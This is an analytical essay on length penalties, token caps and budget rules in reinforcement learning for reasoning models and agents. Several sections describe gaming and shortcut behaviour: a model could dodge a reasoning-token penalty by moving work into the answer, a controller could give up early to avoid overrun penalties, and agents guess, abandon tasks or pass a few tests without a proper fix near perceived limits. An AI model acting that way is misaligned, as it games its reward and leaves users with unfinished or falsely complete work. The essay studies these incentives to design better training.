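Penalizing wrong answers as well can help or hurt, depending on the question. *DARTS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same question. On some questions the right answers were shorter on average, and many of the long ones were verbose or stuck in faulty reasoning. On others the right answers were longer, because the short attempts had jumped to a conclusion. On the second kind of question, a per-token penalty narrows the gap in reward between right and wrong answers.

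### A wide buffer on a number puzzle

He, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared the graded penalty directly with masking in *VL Norm*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and tested it on 1,000 new puzzles. All three versions used dynamic sampling, the higher clipping bound and averaging over all tokens. One added masking, one added the graded penalty and one had neither.

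Masking produced the longest answers and the graded penalty the shortest, but neither raised accuracy. He et al. suggest that answers grew under masking because nothing penalized overlong ones, and that the graded penalty shortened answers so much that it limited exploration.

The paper's penalty probably covered a much larger share of the allowed length than the one in *DAPO*. The buffer was 2,048 tokens, and the cap in the paper's main experiments was 3,072. If the comparison used that cap, the deduction began after only 1,024 tokens, a third of the allowed length. The main experiments also scored answers 1 or 0, where *DAPO* used +1 and −1. If the comparison used 1 and 0 too, a correct answer of 2,048 tokens earned 0.5, and one at the cap earned 0, the same as a short wrong answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a wide, heavy penalty than against a narrow one near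 the cap.

Accuracy did improve when the team left the rewards alone and changed how much weight each rollout had in the update. Long rollouts add more noise. In a test with 128 answers to one mathematics question, the squared deviation of an answer's contribution from the average grew roughly in proportion to its length. The team therefore weighted each rollout by

$$x_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1/L_i}{\sum_j 1/L_j}$$

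where $M$ is a constant. A rollout of 3,000 tokens gets a third of the weight of one with 1,000. Averaging per answer, as in the original GRPO, gives the same ratio, but there all the weights shrink as answers grow longer during training. With the new formula they always add up to the same total. The *DAPO* recipe reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. The version with the new weights reached that level after 375 steps and peaked at 91.3%.

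The paper calls its method unbiased, assuming that rollouts of every length push the model in the same direction on average. That assumption is doubtful when long rollouts are more often wrong. Like averaging per answer, the formula gives each token in a long failed rollout less weight than each token in a short successful one. Still, the result suggests that noise from overlong rollouts was a large part of the problem on this task, and a length penalty doesn't remove that noise.

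### Accuracy and length

Wang and colleagues tried to speed up training by increasing the length penalty from *DAPO*. Performance dropped by 2% to 7% across the tasks they tested. Their discussion gives neither the size of the increase nor the number of tokens it saved, so we can't calculate how much performance fell per token saved. The drop does show that a penalty that works at one strength can hurt performance at a higher one.

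Their own method keeps the standard penalty and changes which rollouts enter the group. For each question, the system generates up to 16 rollouts and normally trains on the seven shortest and the longest one that finished. If six of the seven short rollouts and the long one are correct, the average reward across the eight is 0.875, and the long answer's advantage before any division is only 0.125. If just one of the short rollouts is correct, the average is 0.25 and the long answer's advantage is 0.75. Correct long answers are therefore strongly reinforced only on questions where short ones tend to fail. Training ran 1.29 to 1.77 times as fast as with verl, and average mathematics scores stayed competitive.

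A similar method failed for Nohara and colleagues. Following an earlier proposal called GFPO, they generated 16 rollouts per question and trained on the eight shortest. Answers grew longer than in training without any length control. The software recorded the average length after discarding the long answers, so answers at first seemed to be getting shorter. Nohara and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to avoid long wrong answers because the update excluded them. The method in *DARTS* retains a long rollout for most questions and also keeps the graded penalty, which may explain the different outcome.

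In their main experiment, Nohara and colleagues tested which answer length gives the highest accuracy. They trained three small models on mathematics with different length rules and strengths, and also trained one of them on programming. All runs had a cap of about 16,000 tokens, which fewer than 10% of rollouts exceeded at the start. They left the graded overlong penalty off, so it couldn't interfere with the comparison.

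In many of these comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. It scored 24.7% with the best ALP setting, using about 6,600 tokens per answer, and 19.5% without a length penalty, using more than 12,000. The gap probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because 24.7% is the highest of several settings' scores on the test itself, and a developer would have to choose a setting before seeing those scores.

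The researchers checked both ends of this curve on one model. Runs with very short answers still did worse after equal computing time, which gave them more training steps, so processing fewer tokens in training does not seem to be the only reason for their low scores. To check whether truncation during testing caused the decline at the long end, the researchers doubled the limit on test answers from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The pattern remained, and most answers that ran past the first limit also ran past the second.

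The explanation they favour for the decline is that longer reasoning improves the most common answer but makes individual answers less consistent. Suppose one model solves problem A in 90 of 100 attempts and problem B in 10. Its accuracy is 50%, but its most common answer is right only on A. Another model solves each problem in 45 of 100 attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its accuracy is only 45%, but its most common answer is right on both. In the experiments, longer answers made models more like the second one. A length penalty may therefore help a user who asks once and hurt a user who asks 64 times and takes the majority answer.

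The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B did as well without a penalty as with the best one, or slightly better. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the three models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The best length is evidently longer for harder questions, so one average length can't suit every question. A penalty tuned on AIME 2024 would have lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on AIME 2025.

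### Waiting until the model succeeds

The timing of a penalty also matters, because a model that hasn't yet learned to solve a task may need long, wasteful attempts to find out how. *Shorten After You're Right* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "lazy" length penalty that applies only to correct answers, and only after training accuracy has begun to improve steadily. It penalizes only the tokens beyond the length of the shortest correct answer plus a set margin. If the shortest correct answer to a question has 3,000 tokens and the margin is 1,000, an answer of 3,900 tokens receives no penalty and one of 6,000 tokens is penalized for 2,000.

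Each condition addresses a known danger. Wrong answers gain nothing by being short, which prevents the collapse into instant guesses that Yang and colleagues saw with their linear penalty. The delay protects early exploration. The margin leaves room for answers of different lengths and, because it starts from the shortest correct answer, sets a separate budget for each question. However, a lucky 200-token guess could then set the budget for carefully reasoned answers to the same question.

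In a logic setting, the average response length over all training steps fell by 40% and performance rose by 14 points. In mathematics, length fell by 33% with no loss of performance. These averages measure the tokens generated during training, which the team wanted to reduce, and the finished model's answers may have shortened by a different amount. The gain in logic is striking because unchanged accuracy is a good result for most other length rules. All three conditions were applied together, so the gain can't be credited to any one of them.

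Short-RL, an earlier method from the same researchers, could switch the penalty off entirely if accuracy in the batch dropped, according to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) describes a smoother version that raises or lowers the penalty rate as the model's performance changes. On mathematics tests, it cut length by more than half with comparable accuracy and avoided the collapse seen with a fixed rate. However, such a rule responds to the model's overall progress and doesn't distinguish between easy and hard questions in the same batch.

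### A price that the user can change

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) documents a per-token penalty in a commercial model. DeepSeek wanted one model that could reason briefly or at length on request. During training, the model's instructions therefore began with a line stating a reasoning effort between 1 and 100, and the penalty depended on that number:

$$r^{\text{len}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

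Here $b$ is the effort, $b_{\min}$ the lowest effort used in training, $\ell$ the number of reasoning tokens and $L_{\text{norm}}$ a reference length. $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible deduction. The rate $k(b)$ falls exponentially as effort rises, and $\tau$ determines how quickly. DeepSeek's service, launched in September 2026, offers low, high and max settings, which correspond to efforts of 50, 75 and 100.

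The formula puts a price on further reasoning. Suppose $\tau$ is 25 and 1,000 tokens cost 0.01 points at low effort, with a correct answer worth 1 point. Another 1,000 tokens are then worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. At max effort, the same tokens cost about 0.0014 points, so a gain of 0.14 percentage points is enough. (These values are invented for illustration.)

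The model learns different behaviour at each effort only if the training algorithm preserves these differences in penalty. DeepSeek compares rollouts only with others for the same question at the same effort, and it subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group where every answer is right, dividing would cancel $k(b)$, just as it cancels $\lambda$ in the basic per-token penalty. The pressure to shorten answers to easy questions would then be the same at every effort, and the user's setting would have much less effect on those answers.

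If the maximum deduction $C_{\max}$ is smaller than the reward for a correct answer, a long correct answer never scores lower than a short wrong one. But the penalty stops growing once a rollout reaches the maximum. With $C_{\max}$ at 0.2 and a deduction of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, rollouts of 21,000 and 60,000 tokens both lose 0.2. The penalty doesn't discourage looping beyond the maximum, so this design still needs a length cap.

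### Avoiding the penalty without saving work

Reasoning models usually write their working in a marked block and then give the answer. The penalty in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts only reasoning tokens. If those are the tokens inside the block, a model could close the block after 500 tokens, keep working through the problem in the answer, and be penalized for only those 500. The formula allows this, but that doesn't mean the model does it.

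Such a shift would defeat the purpose of the penalty when the goal is to generate fewer tokens overall. Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, train small models to run on phones. They use reinforcement learning to discourage long reasoning because each token takes time and power, and the stored results for earlier tokens fill the memory. Moving the same work to another part of the response saves none of these. The direct fix is to count the whole response. A developer who wants to leave room for long final answers, such as program code, could instead set a separate limit for them.

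Measuring only the reasoning block would also make such a model look more efficient than it is. Xia and colleagues avoid this in their tests by reporting reasoning and answer tokens together, although their budget covers reasoning alone.

A model can also avoid a penalty by stopping before it has solved the question. Xia and colleagues train a controller, a separate model that directs a reasoning model whose weights stay fixed. Before each step, the controller receives the remaining budget and chooses one of seven strategies, such as planning, checking or concluding. It also writes the first few words of the step, for example "Wait, let me verify". If the reward penalized only exceeding the budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by concluding early on questions it hadn't solved.

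Suppose the controller has used 40% of its budget without finding the answer. If it continues, it has a 20% chance of solving the question within the budget and an 80% chance of overrunning by 50% and still getting the answer wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the deduction equals the overrun, continuing earns $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.2$ points on average. Giving up earns 0, so training would favour giving up.

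The repair is to penalize wrong answers for unused budget too. With $b_T$ as the fraction of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \alpha \min(b_T, 0) & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ -\alpha\,|b_T| & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations of up to 10% of the budget carry no penalty. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, giving up now costs 0.6 points because 60% of the budget is unused, so continuing is better.

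With DeepSeek's distilled 7B model as the reasoner, the trained controller raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 51.3% to 60.0% and cut the average response from 13,031 tokens to 8,200. On the easier MATH-500, it used 57% fewer tokens, but accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.2%. Before reinforcement learning, a controller trained only to imitate examples scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 82.2% on MATH-500, using slightly more tokens than the final controller. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved accuracy and shortened responses, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for unused budget.

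That penalty has its own drawback. A correct answer earns 1 point whether it uses 30% or 95% of the budget, so the reward doesn't encourage the controller to use less than its budget. A wrong answer earns the most when the controller uses almost exactly its budget, even if the question is beyond the model's ability and stopping early would be sensible.

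## Whether an abrupt limit teaches finishing early or racing the limit

An abrupt limit gives a model two opposing incentives. There is no penalty for using more tokens below the cap, which encourages the model to use them all. But a rollout that crosses the cap gets no reward, which encourages the model to stop well short of it. If the first incentive is stronger, the model races the limit, using its whole allowance and taking worse or riskier shortcuts as the end approaches. If the second is stronger, the model finishes early. Which is stronger depends mostly on how much the model still gains from further work and how well it can tell how close it is to the cap.

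### When more tokens are worth spending

Let $p(t)$ be the chance that the model is right if it answers after $t$ tokens, and suppose at first that it has an exact count of the tokens remaining. Under a zero-reward cutoff, continuing raises the expected reward whenever $p$ will be even slightly higher at some later point before the cap. Under a length penalty, $p$ must rise enough to outweigh the added penalty. For the per-token penalty in the earlier example, that means more than about one percentage point per 1,000 tokens. In *DAPO*'s buffer, 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.24, and right and wrong answers are 2 points apart, so $p$ must rise by more than about 12 percentage points.

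Now suppose the model can't tell exactly where the cap is. Another 1,000 tokens would raise $p$ from 60% to 70%, but the cap might come first. If the risk of that is $h$, continuing earns $0.7(1-h)$ on average and stopping earns 0.6. Stopping is better once $h$ exceeds $1 - 0.6/0.7$, or about 14%. For a single token, the model should stop when

$$h(t) > \frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

where $p'(t)$ is the gain in $p$ from one more token and $h(t)$ is the chance that the cap ends the rollout at that token.

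The table shows the safety margin this implies if the error in the model's count of its own tokens is normally distributed and $p$ is around 60% when the model has to decide.

| Standard deviation of the error | Margin if $p$ rises 1 point per 1,000 tokens | Margin if $p$ rises 5 points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 tokens | 0 tokens |
| 500 tokens | about 1,400 | about 1,100 |
| 2,000 tokens | about 4,500 | about 2,800 |

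A model trained with a length cap learns to leave a safety margin if it can't tell how close it is to the cap, and to use the full allowance if it can. The margin is smaller when the answer is still improving quickly.

The same reward also encourages guessing at the end. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) treats correct completion, incorrect completion and no completion as competing outcomes for a response under a token budget. A zero-reward cutoff gives incorrect and unfinished responses the same reward. A model with 300 tokens left and a proof that needs 2,000 therefore loses nothing by guessing, and the guess might be right. Scoring an unfinished rollout above a wrong answer would remove this incentive, but it would also reward the model for running on whenever it was unsure. Masking has the same problem when the average is recomputed.

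Experiments can partly answer whether $p$ is still rising near the cap. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) interrupted several open models after set amounts of reasoning and made them answer. For most of them, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand tokens and then began to level off. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. Where $p$ is flat, more reasoning doesn't help, so even a small risk of hitting the cap makes stopping better. Under a cap of 20,000 tokens, a model has a reason to race only on questions where $p$ is still rising near that point. There may be many such questions even if the average curve is flat, because the average also includes questions that the model solved much earlier.

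### The best policy and the one that training finds

The calculation describes the best policy, which training may not reach. GRPO can only compare rollouts that the model produced. *SIRI* (2025), which trains with a zero-reward cutoff, points out that the cutoff works when a group contains a correct answer below the limit and other answers above it. If every rollout ends at 3,000 tokens, a 20,000-token cap has no effect on the group, and the model can't learn that another 10,000 tokens would have helped.

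Below the cap, the reward pushes length up only if longer rollouts for the same question are right more often than shorter ones, and down only if they are right less often. Wang and colleagues found questions of both kinds. The way the loss averages over tokens can also change length, even when accuracy doesn't vary with length.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, includes a useful test of whether the risk of losing the reward teaches a model to stop. The first version of its format rule required only that the model mark off its reasoning. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stagnated, because the model wrote its answer and then kept adding garbled text, which the rule did not penalize. The second version also required the response to end properly after the answer and gave no credit otherwise. This prevented the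 runaway growth, because a response that ran on to the cap now lost the reward.

### Two kinds of time limit

Reinforcement learning researchers had already met this problem in simulated robots and simple games. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes limits that belong to the task from limits added for convenience in training. If the goal is to travel as far as possible in 300 steps, the limit is part of the task. If the goal is to walk indefinitely, a developer may still stop every training episode after 300 steps, because frequent restarts give the learner more varied experience. The software often treats both cases the same way, as if no reward could follow the last step.

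When the limit belongs to the task, the agent needs to know how much time remains. Otherwise, two situations that look identical can call for different actions. In the paper's simplest example, the Last Moment problem, the agent starts in state A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. Every further step in B gives a reward of -1. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump, since the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that observes the remaining time can learn this plan. Without that information, an agent can do no better than stay in A forever.

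In the Queue of Cars problem, a car is stuck behind slow traffic nine slots from its exit, and only reaching the exit earns a reward. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of causing a collision. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and overtaking leaves it in place the other 10% of the time. With one step left, overtaking succeeds 80% of the time and waiting only 50%, so overtaking is better. With two steps left, waiting first and overtaking only if that fails succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away, so the risk is worth taking only on the last step. The agent that saw the remaining time learned to adjust its risks in this way, while agents without that information settled on a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each position.

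The best-known result concerns Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it was trained with a 300-step limit and given the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, in a dive that would have ended in a fall if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this a "photo finish". The agent that wasn't given the time remaining didn't learn to dive. When later rewards counted as much as immediate ones, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

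The dive is sensible if distance at step 300 is really what matters. It is a defect if the developer wanted a robot that keeps hopping. For that case, Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means estimating the reward that the agent would have earned after the interruption. The training target for a step becomes

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task really ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

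where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, $\hat v(s')$ the estimated future reward from there, and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. An agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

In a small grid world, an agent had three steps to reach one of two goals, worth 50 and 20 points, and lost a point for every move. The ordinary agent always headed for the nearer goal, even without enough time to get there. The agent that could see the time remaining stayed put when it couldn't reach a goal. The agent trained with bootstrapping headed for the more valuable goal, as if it had all the time it needed.

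*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used library of training environments, labels the end of an episode a termination if the task has succeeded or failed and a truncation if time has merely run out. The paper gives the example of a race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, a driver can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash moments later, but if it is a truncation, the driver should continue as if the race went on, which is slower but safer.

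### The equivalent for language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that a language model terminates by producing the token that ends the response. Hitting the cap is truncation, but the zero-reward cutoff treats it as a failed termination. This is right if users will face the same cap and an unfinished answer is useless to them. A quick guess near the cap is then the best the model can do. But developers often choose the cap to save memory and waiting time, and in that case any shortcuts it teaches are an unintended result of training, like Hopper's dive.

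A language model may also be able to learn where the cap is without being told. Pardo and colleagues note that if the limit never changes, an agent needs to know only the elapsed time, which it could measure itself. A language model's input includes its output so far, so it could in principle tell how much of the limit it has used. A developer can also tell the model how much remains. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), the agent's prompt includes a notice that it will learn after each step how many tokens it has left.

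Bootstrapping is harder to copy because it needs a value model, a second model that estimates future reward from an unfinished response. GRPO has no value model. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, builds on PPO, an older method that has one, and uses the value model to learn from incomplete rollouts. Training pauses generation after a window of 8,000 tokens, updates the model on the tokens generated so far, and continues the unfinished rollouts in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in total.

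To update on an unfinished rollout, the method assumes that the next, unwritten token won't change the estimated value. The last token before the pause therefore gets an advantage of zero. Earlier tokens get credit or blame according to how the estimate changed just after them. With the paper's settings, the influence of later estimates fades over roughly 20 tokens, so the interruption mainly affects tokens near the end of the window. The value model learns only from finished rollouts, so errors in its estimates don't feed back into its training.

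With Qwen2.5-32B, the method scored 62 on AIME 2024, compared with 50 for *DAPO*. It took 60% less time than ordinary PPO to reach a similar score, and its answers ended up longer. This shows that an interruption at 8,000 tokens need not teach a model to finish by 8,000 tokens. However, a rollout cut off at the 24,000-token limit presumably still counts as a failure, because the reward is 1 for a response that contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The speed comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from handling the interruption correctly and how much from keeping the hardware busy.

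*T2SPO* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that work over many turns. In its PPO training, it sets the future value to zero if the run truly ended and uses the value model's estimate if something cut the run short.

Masking looks like a crude substitute for bootstrapping in GRPO. It treats every truncated rollout as if it would have earned the average reward, whereas a good value model could assign a higher value to a nearly finished proof than to one stuck in a loop.

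### How well models track their own token use

The safety margin depends on how accurately a model can judge its position, and current models aren't very good at it. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate the length of their context, meaning all the text available to them. For long contexts, the guesses clustered at a few values, such as 6,200 or 9,800 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, and GPT-5.4 came closest. The paper suggests that these values may come from token counts in the models' training data.

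Besides knowing the token count, a model must predict how many more tokens it needs. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested this prediction separately. They recorded five models working without a budget on four tasks, including fixing software and managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given turn, told the model how much it had used so far, and asked it either to estimate a range for how much more it would need or to say that the task was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task, wrong estimates were more often too low than too high.

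On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. This rate changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. A model with such estimates would have little reason to hurry until very late, and would often hit a cap it had expected to stay under. Training could correct this bias by making answers shorter in general, without making the model any better at counting.

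Models also don't automatically use all the tokens they are allowed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with requests to reason for 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the model used 433, 667 and 735 on average. It exceeded the 256-token request on 82.5% of problems and the 1,024-token request on 15.7%. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. Both models seem to have used roughly as many tokens as the problem needed, adjusting somewhat towards the request. These results come from a number in a prompt, though, which isn't the same as a cap that the model has experienced thousands of times in training.

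### Shortcuts near a perceived limit

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports a striking case of racing. Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software, and had to redesign it for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model summarized its progress and hurried to finish tasks as it neared the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text it can work with. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety".

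Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the shortcuts, so Cognition added more at the end. A better fix was to enable a one-million-token context window but cap use at 200,000 tokens, after which the model worked normally. Devin was still using no more text than the old limit allowed, and only the apparent limit had changed. This suggests that the shortcuts depended on the model's estimate of its remaining room rather than on the length of the text. Cognition gives no figures for how often the shortcuts occurred or how much the change reduced them.

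It also isn't known what in training produced the behaviour, and Cognition's remarks about the training are guesses from outside Anthropic. A hard limit in reinforcement learning could have produced it, since running out of room would count as failure and training would favour wrapping up before then. Anthropic could also have trained the model directly to save its progress before the context window filled up, or the model could have picked up the habit from examples.

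*Ring-Zero* reports something similar in a model whose training is documented. Only rollouts that ended in the required format earned credit, and the paper says that the trillion-parameter model learned to abandon its reasoning and guess as it approached what it took to be the limit. The stopping calculation predicts this behavior, but the only evidence is one example, in which the model has to count the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal. It gives up on a systematic count, citing "the time I've invested and the ambiguity", and guesses 20. The answer is 110, since any horizontal and vertical line that don't meet on the diagonal form a triangle with it. *Ring-Zero* doesn't show how close the model was to its limit or how often it guessed like this. The quoted remark doesn't mention tokens either, so the model may just have been stuck.

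Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured the behaviour more systematically in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving a stack of $n$ disks between pegs takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. A panel of language models then searched the six models' reasoning for claims that the task needed more tokens than were available. The table shows how many of each model's failures involved giving up with such a claim.

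| Model | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cognition had trouble with, is near the bottom. The two findings are compatible, because abandoning a puzzle is different from rushing the end of a long programming job. But they suggest that "context anxiety" covers several behaviours that may have different causes.

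The models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they had voiced such worries and underestimated it by 19% when they had not. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when they voiced the worries, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks, and correct answers were 54% longer. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since a model that is struggling or has already written a lot has more reason to mention its limits. Some of the worries may also have been reasonable. A 12-disk puzzle takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens at ten tokens per move, before any reasoning, and typical output limits are 60,000 to 128,000 tokens, according to the paper.

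Igbinedion and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to imitate correct solutions without such worries. On five-disk puzzles, which weren't in its training examples, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and the rate of detected worries fell from 0.28 to 0.12. A version trained on all correct solutions, including those with worries, reached only 46.7% accuracy. A model can evidently acquire or lose this behaviour through imitation alone, so finding it in a finished model doesn't show that a hard cap taught it.

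### Response lengths under different caps

The available measurements don't show response lengths clustering just below the cap, as they would if models commonly raced the limit. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained with maximum lengths of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. With the lower maximum, most responses had fewer than 256 tokens, a quarter of the cap. With the higher maximum, lengths were spread much more evenly over the whole range, but most responses still didn't end near the limit.

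Under the tight cap, the model stopped much further below the limit than its uncertainty about how many tokens it had used would justify, possibly because short correct answers earned most of the early rewards and it never went back to exploring longer ones. Responses under 256 tokens were right more than 80% of the time, and those over 1,024 tokens less than 30%. Harder questions tend to get longer responses, so this difference doesn't mean that the longer reasoning reduced accuracy.

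*Ring-Zero* offers the best evidence for the opposite view. It trained a 104-billion-parameter model with windows of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The larger window led to responses nearly twice as long, with little gain in reward, and the paper concludes that the model "blindly fills" the space. Responses also grew on easy questions that the model already answered correctly. The stopping calculation can't explain this growth, because further tokens could add almost nothing on those questions. A more likely cause is that the early stage of training averaged the loss over all tokens, in which case the window mainly limited the growth rather than causing it. In a separate comparison, averaging over all tokens made responses grow, while averaging within each answer kept their length flat.

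A later stage of the same project supports this reading. It averaged within each answer and gave each question one of three windows, with a matching instruction in the prompt. On mathematics tests, the trillion-parameter model then averaged 2,353 tokens in the setting trained with a 4,000-token window, 8,085 in the one trained with 16,000, and 20,817 in the one trained with 64,000. Some responses may still have reached the limit, but the averages would be much higher if the model habitually used its whole allowance.

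In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced the share of test answers that hit a 32,000-token cap from 22.55% to 6.54%, and the average length from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. Training on mathematics or code also reduced truncation. This again looks like learning to finish, but the comparison is with the model before training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a length rule. The rising lengths in *DLER* are weak evidence of racing the limit because the mix of questions changed during training. Lengths also drifted towards the cap in some masked runs, but masking had removed much or all of the penalty for reaching it.

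### Conditions that favour each outcome

A zero-reward cutoff is most likely to teach a model to finish early when the cap is tight enough that many rollouts hit it, the model can still solve some of the questions in less space, and it tracks its position in the response poorly. These conditions are common in current experiments with single mathematics answers. Responses can become much shorter than the cap requires, which may reduce accuracy on hard questions where the model would have gained from continuing.

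A model can race the limit only if it knows fairly accurately how many tokens it has left, more work still improves its chances near the end, and a last-minute guess or shortcut can earn the reward. Agents on long programming tasks meet these conditions better than models answering mathematics questions. Their remaining work is often useful, software may tell them how much room they have left, and passing a few tests can earn the reward without a proper fix. If the cutoff stayed the same, better token tracking would make racing more likely, because the model would need a smaller safety margin. A penalty on each token would still discourage the agent from using the whole budget, although it may keep taking shortcuts if they save enough tokens.

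The evidence is stronger for finishing early than for racing, but neither Cognition nor the studies of worried reasoning showed that a training cap caused what they observed. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model under the same cutoff and showing only one of them how many tokens it has left. After training, they could vary the displayed number without changing the real limit, much as Cognition did with the larger window. If the copy that saw the number used more of its allowance and took more shortcuts whenever the number was low, the cutoff would have taught it to race.

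## Whether these rules teach restraint

"Restraint" can mean at least four things, and a model that looks restrained because it writes shorter answers after training with a length rule may have one without the others. It might stop when the work is done, keep to a stated limit that nobody enforces, do so on new tasks and with resources it never had to save in training, or leave the limit alone when it could enlarge or evade it.

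The claim that a length rule in training produces a restrained model therefore needs four premises:

1. The model learns to stop when further work isn't worth its cost.
2. It learns to keep to a stated limit when nothing cuts it off.
3. It does this on new tasks and with new resources.
4. It doesn't try to enlarge or evade the limit.

Most experiments on length use a single cap without telling the model what it is, so they provide evidence about stopping but not about whether the model would keep to a limit that a user states. The best evidence on stated limits comes from *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, which researchers at Apple and Oxford published in October 2026.

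### Ten rules for staying within a budget

The team trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters as multi-turn agents. In AppWorld, an agent handles requests by writing Python code that operates simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves around a small grid described to it only in text. The AppWorld budgets limited tokens, app calls, or steps (turns of the model), and the BabyAI budgets limited turns. Each agent trained in one environment with one kind of budget, which gives eight settings across the two model sizes.

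Every agent was told its total budget at the start of a task and, after each turn, how much remained. If it went over, it was also told by how much. The budget varied from task to task. The larger model trained on six step budgets between 10 and 29. A model trained only for success would have stayed within the smallest budget in about 1% of its runs and within the largest in about 90%.

The team measured success within the budget, which counts a solved task only if the run stayed within its budget. It also measured natural compliance, the share of runs that end within a stated budget when nothing cuts them off.

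Showing the models their budgets was not enough to keep them within those budgets. Before this training, the larger model solved 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19%. When given token budgets, the larger model exceeded them in more than half of its runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same budgets shown but only success rewarded, improved the models, but they still complied poorly with the budgets.

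The ten budget rules differ mainly in how much they reduce the reward for exceeding the budget. The table shows the reward for a run that uses 150% of its budget. Within the budget, the reward is 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failure, except under the two rules that penalize usage before the limit. The last column gives each rule's mean shortfall, in percentage points, from the highest success rate that any rule achieved at the same budget. The team averaged these shortfalls over the budgets in each setting and then over the eight settings.

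| Rule | Solved, 50% over budget | Failed, 50% over budget | Mean shortfall, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined penalty: learned price for any overrun, plus a charge for its size | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 2.92 |
| Zero reward for any overrun, but the run may finish | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Charge proportional to spending, from the first action | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Charge beyond the budget that gradually levels off | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
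| S-shaped charge that begins before the budget | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Reward for success that decays beyond the budget | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
| −1 for any overrun | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned price for any overrun, whatever its size | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 7.46 |
| Run cut off at the budget | cut off, 0 | cut off, 0 | 7.56 |
| Adapted *DAPO* penalty | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

The study takes some of these rules from the training of released models. The −1 rule comes from Kimi K3, and the penalty that applies from the first action onward comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

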